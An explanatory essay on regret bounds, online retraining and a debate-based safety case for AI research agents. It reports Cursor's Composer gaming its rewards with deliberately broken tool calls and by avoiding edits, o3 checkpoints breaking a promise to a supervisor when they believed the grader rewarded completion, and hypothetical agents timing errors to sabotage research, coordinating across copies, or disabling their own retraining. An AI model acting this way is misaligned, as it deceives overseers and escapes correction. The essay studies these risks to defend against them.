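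For convex losses, a simple change that does much better is to have k separate learners take turns, so that each one receives feedback on its last decision before it makes the next. Each learner makes T/k decisions with a regret of about ρ√(T/k), so their total regret is about ρ√(kT). With this change, the system in this example reaches 10% after 100 days.

An AI system can cause harm even when each decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't tell what an AI system is doing, things can still get worse with each step. Retraining won't prevent this if the people giving feedback see nothing wrong with each step. The low-stakes argument therefore needs a way to judge decisions that humans can't easily judge themselves.

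### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines the low-stakes argument with one such method. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results.

In debate, one AI system defends an answer and another looks for flaws. A human, or a model that imitates human judgement, decides small disputed points, and training rewards the winner. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns a probability to each. They hope honesty is the best strategy in this game.

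The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. When both sides play this well, the system is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, online training stops the error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim relies on continual retraining. Developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and they retrain the system every k steps with the same rewards as before. Without retraining, new types of questions could raise the error rate, or a system that behaved well during training could stop doing so once deployed.

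For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues restrict what the agent can do. For a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it works in a data centre with no outside connection, and then it sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. A separately trained "checker" debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements and assume that the system is not extremely superhuman.

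They then ask how many bad actions the agent would need for successful sabotage. Suppose it needs 50 and takes 10,000 actions per run, of which 0.1%, or about 10, are errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least 50 in one run is less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

Because debate leaves some errors even after perfect training, the regret bound gains a second term and becomes ρk√T + ρε′T, up to constants. For ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the terms are:

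| Decisions | ρk√T | ρε′T | Total as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2% |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million | 1.1% |

The total is no longer sublinear. The bound never falls below 1% of the maximum, however long the system runs, so the fourth claim has to hold for a permanent error rate.

Buhl and colleagues are frank about what is missing:

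- **Exploration.** A system might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. They don't yet know how to rule this out.
- **Hidden flaws.** A dishonest debater might use an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. They believe that their version of debate avoids this, but only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer.
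- **Human judgement.** Random mistakes by the judges average out during training, but shared biases do not.

They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, though they think it could hold for early systems that help with alignment research.

### Do the bounds apply to neural networks?

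The proof for online gradient descent requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes the same point in its research agenda and hopes that theories closer to real neural networks can fill the gap.

Christiano replies that the comparator should be the best model that training can find. If training misses an aligned model that performs better, it probably also misses unaligned models that perform better, so developers who care about safety don't fall behind those who don't. In 2021, Christiano knew of no experiments that contradicted an online bound for neural networks, which is a reason to expect such a bound but doesn't prove one.

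Retraining a model on a new product configuration can make it forget what it learned about older ones that are still in use. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines this problem in models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, using five years of data on 25 configurations. Storing all past data would avoid the problem but was often infeasible. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and online learning.

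Even a proven regret bound would help only if the comparator class contained a good policy. Christiano answers that every alignment method has to show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that showing this would also provide a good policy to compare against. That is fair, but it means the regret bound can't be the evidence that a good policy can be found.

### Systems that already learn after deployment

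Most language models still don't learn from use. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers usually deploy a model as a "static artifact". But some companies now retrain their models on data from real users.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each round of training uses billions of tokens, and Cursor tests the result before releasing it. In randomised comparisons with users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

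The model also learned to exploit its rewards in two ways:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a bad score. Cursor now counts such calls as failures.
- The model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward.

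Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to notice than a simulation does. Both fixes fit the low-stakes argument, since the mistakes were small and people corrected them before they did much harm. But people made those corrections by changing the reward, and further training on the old reward would have made both problems worse.

Other companies retrain less often. Meta released eight new versions of a model for social chat characters between July 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight increased users' engagement in week-long randomised tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. However, engagement may differ from what is good for users.

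Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a more cautious process at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Its customer-service model learns from its own failures:

1. An outside frontier model inspects real conversations around the clock and decides whether each failure was the model's fault or came from faulty tools or instructions.
2. For failures of the model, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and writes a correction.
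3. A copy of the customer-service model that can see the correction acts as teacher, and the model learns to make similar decisions without seeing it.
4. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well on simulated conversations, does well in a comparison with real customers, and gets a person's approval.

Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The rate for GPT-5.4, the model that Keeta wanted to replace, was 4.60%. Satisfaction among real customers started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it.

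The team also tried other ways of learning from the same corrections. One taught the model to pass customers straight to human staff, and the resulting model succeeded in only 15.1% of simulated cases. Retraining can thus make a system much worse, so the tests before release matter. Standard regret bounds cover a learner that uses each new predictor immediately, without such tests.

These results show that repeated retraining can lower error rates in real products. However, none of the three companies measured regret against a fixed comparator, and a single error in any of their products usually does little damage. A failure rate of 1.97% would mean about 20,000 failures in a million conversations, which may be tolerable for late pizza deliveries but not for higher-stakes decisions.

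### What if the system learns to please its grader?

Jiang and colleagues chose not to reward their model for customer satisfaction. Most customers never give a rating, and many ratings reflect a late courier or bad food. Any measure that training can use is a substitute for what people want, and a regret bound limits only the losses on that measure.

A capable model may even learn to aim for the measure directly. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task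 while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the two preferences are swapped.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
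| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average trend across 14 evaluations of harmless coding-style choices, though its strength varied between evaluations. The influence of users and developers, when the documents set them against authorities other than the grader, changed much less. The results come from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

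More training may not solve the problem, because a model that pleases the grader and a model that shares the developers' aims behave identically and get the same reward as long as the grader rewards what developers want. In a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers add that even a perfect grader would not be enough, because the model might behave differently where nobody grades it.

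The low-stakes argument partly addresses the problem of a system that wants only to please its grader, because grading continues during deployment. If debate evaluates every action accurately, such a system still has a reason to act well, whereas a frozen model that nobody grades does not. But if the grader gives full marks to harmful actions in 1% of cases, a system can take 10,000 harmful actions in a million decisions with no regret on the grader's scores, and retraining will not reduce that number.

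### Errors that the system chooses

Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random. UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced system could control when they happen, which would be the worst case for safety.

In the sabotage example, the agent makes about 10 errors per run and needs 50 to sabotage a run. Over 1,000 runs, it makes about 10,000 errors. If it can choose when to make them, it could commit 50 in each of 200 runs and none in the other 800. Its overall error rate would still be 0.1%, but it would have sabotaged a fifth of the research.

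Buhl and colleagues prepare for this by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible. They rely on retraining to limit the number of errors in each run, and on resets to stop the agent from coordinating between runs. But retraining can't help a run that has already ended, so the latency k has to be short enough to stop a burst of errors partway through. They also acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

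UK AISI suggests averaging many outputs so that no decision depends on a single one. If each of three answers is independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority answer is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if all three copies deliberately give wrong answers to the same question.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest applying online training to possible actions before the agent takes any of them. The agent would propose many candidates, and debate would find errors while they were still harmless. They expect this to help keep the error rate stable in high-stakes settings, but not to solve the problem that a single error could be disastrous.

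### An error that stops the correction

All of these bounds assume that retraining continues. If a system even once disables its own retraining or gains control over the feedback, its losses could grow with every further decision, and no later data would correct them.

Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting excludes this case, because it requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take control from humans. The proof is therefore sound, but developers must show in some other way that this assumption holds. Buhl and colleagues note that a full safety case may need evidence that the agent won't disable online training. The isolated data centre makes it harder for the agent to disable training, but the regret bound does not.

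One possible remedy is a second AI system that searches, in simulation, for situations in which the first would do something irreversible. The searcher can sometimes fail, because developers can run it repeatedly before deployment. If each search independently has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous situation, the chance that six searches all miss it is one in a million. A guarantee on the searcher's average performance would then provide something close to a worst-case guarantee for the system it tests.

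For this to work, the searcher must be able to learn to find such situations, and its misses must not all have the same cause. Feedback is also one-sided, because developers can check a successful search by running the simulation, but when a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the searcher missed something.
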